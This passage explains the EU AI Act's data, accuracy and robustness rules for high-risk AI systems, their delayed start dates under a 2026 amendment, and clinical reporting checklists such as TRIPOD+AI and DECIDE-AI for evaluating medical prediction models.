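The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems but no minimum score. Under the data rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as amended in July 2026, test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent the purpose requires. A provider can meet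 these criteria with a combination of datasets. One hospital's held-out test set would probably be weak evidence for a system sold to very different hospitals.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A buyer can compare these with its own minimum requirements, but overall accuracy may be a poor measure of performance on a rare critical class.

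Systems trained and tested on data that reflect their setting of use should be presumed to comply with the Act's relevant data requirement, according to a passage reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* page. The presumption doesn't extend to the accuracy and robustness rules in Article 15.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products covered by Annex I. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same dates for the accuracy rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply. An institution must also determine whether its tool is high-risk. The same classifier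 might be high-risk when it helps to prioritise emergency patients, but not when a researcher uses it to count diagnoses.

Medical reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose in published studies. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for clinical prediction models, covers where and when the data were collected, how the evaluation data differ from the development data, and performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early trials in live care and covers safety, errors and how staff use the system. A study can follow these guidelines fully and still describe a model that fails a hospital's minimums.
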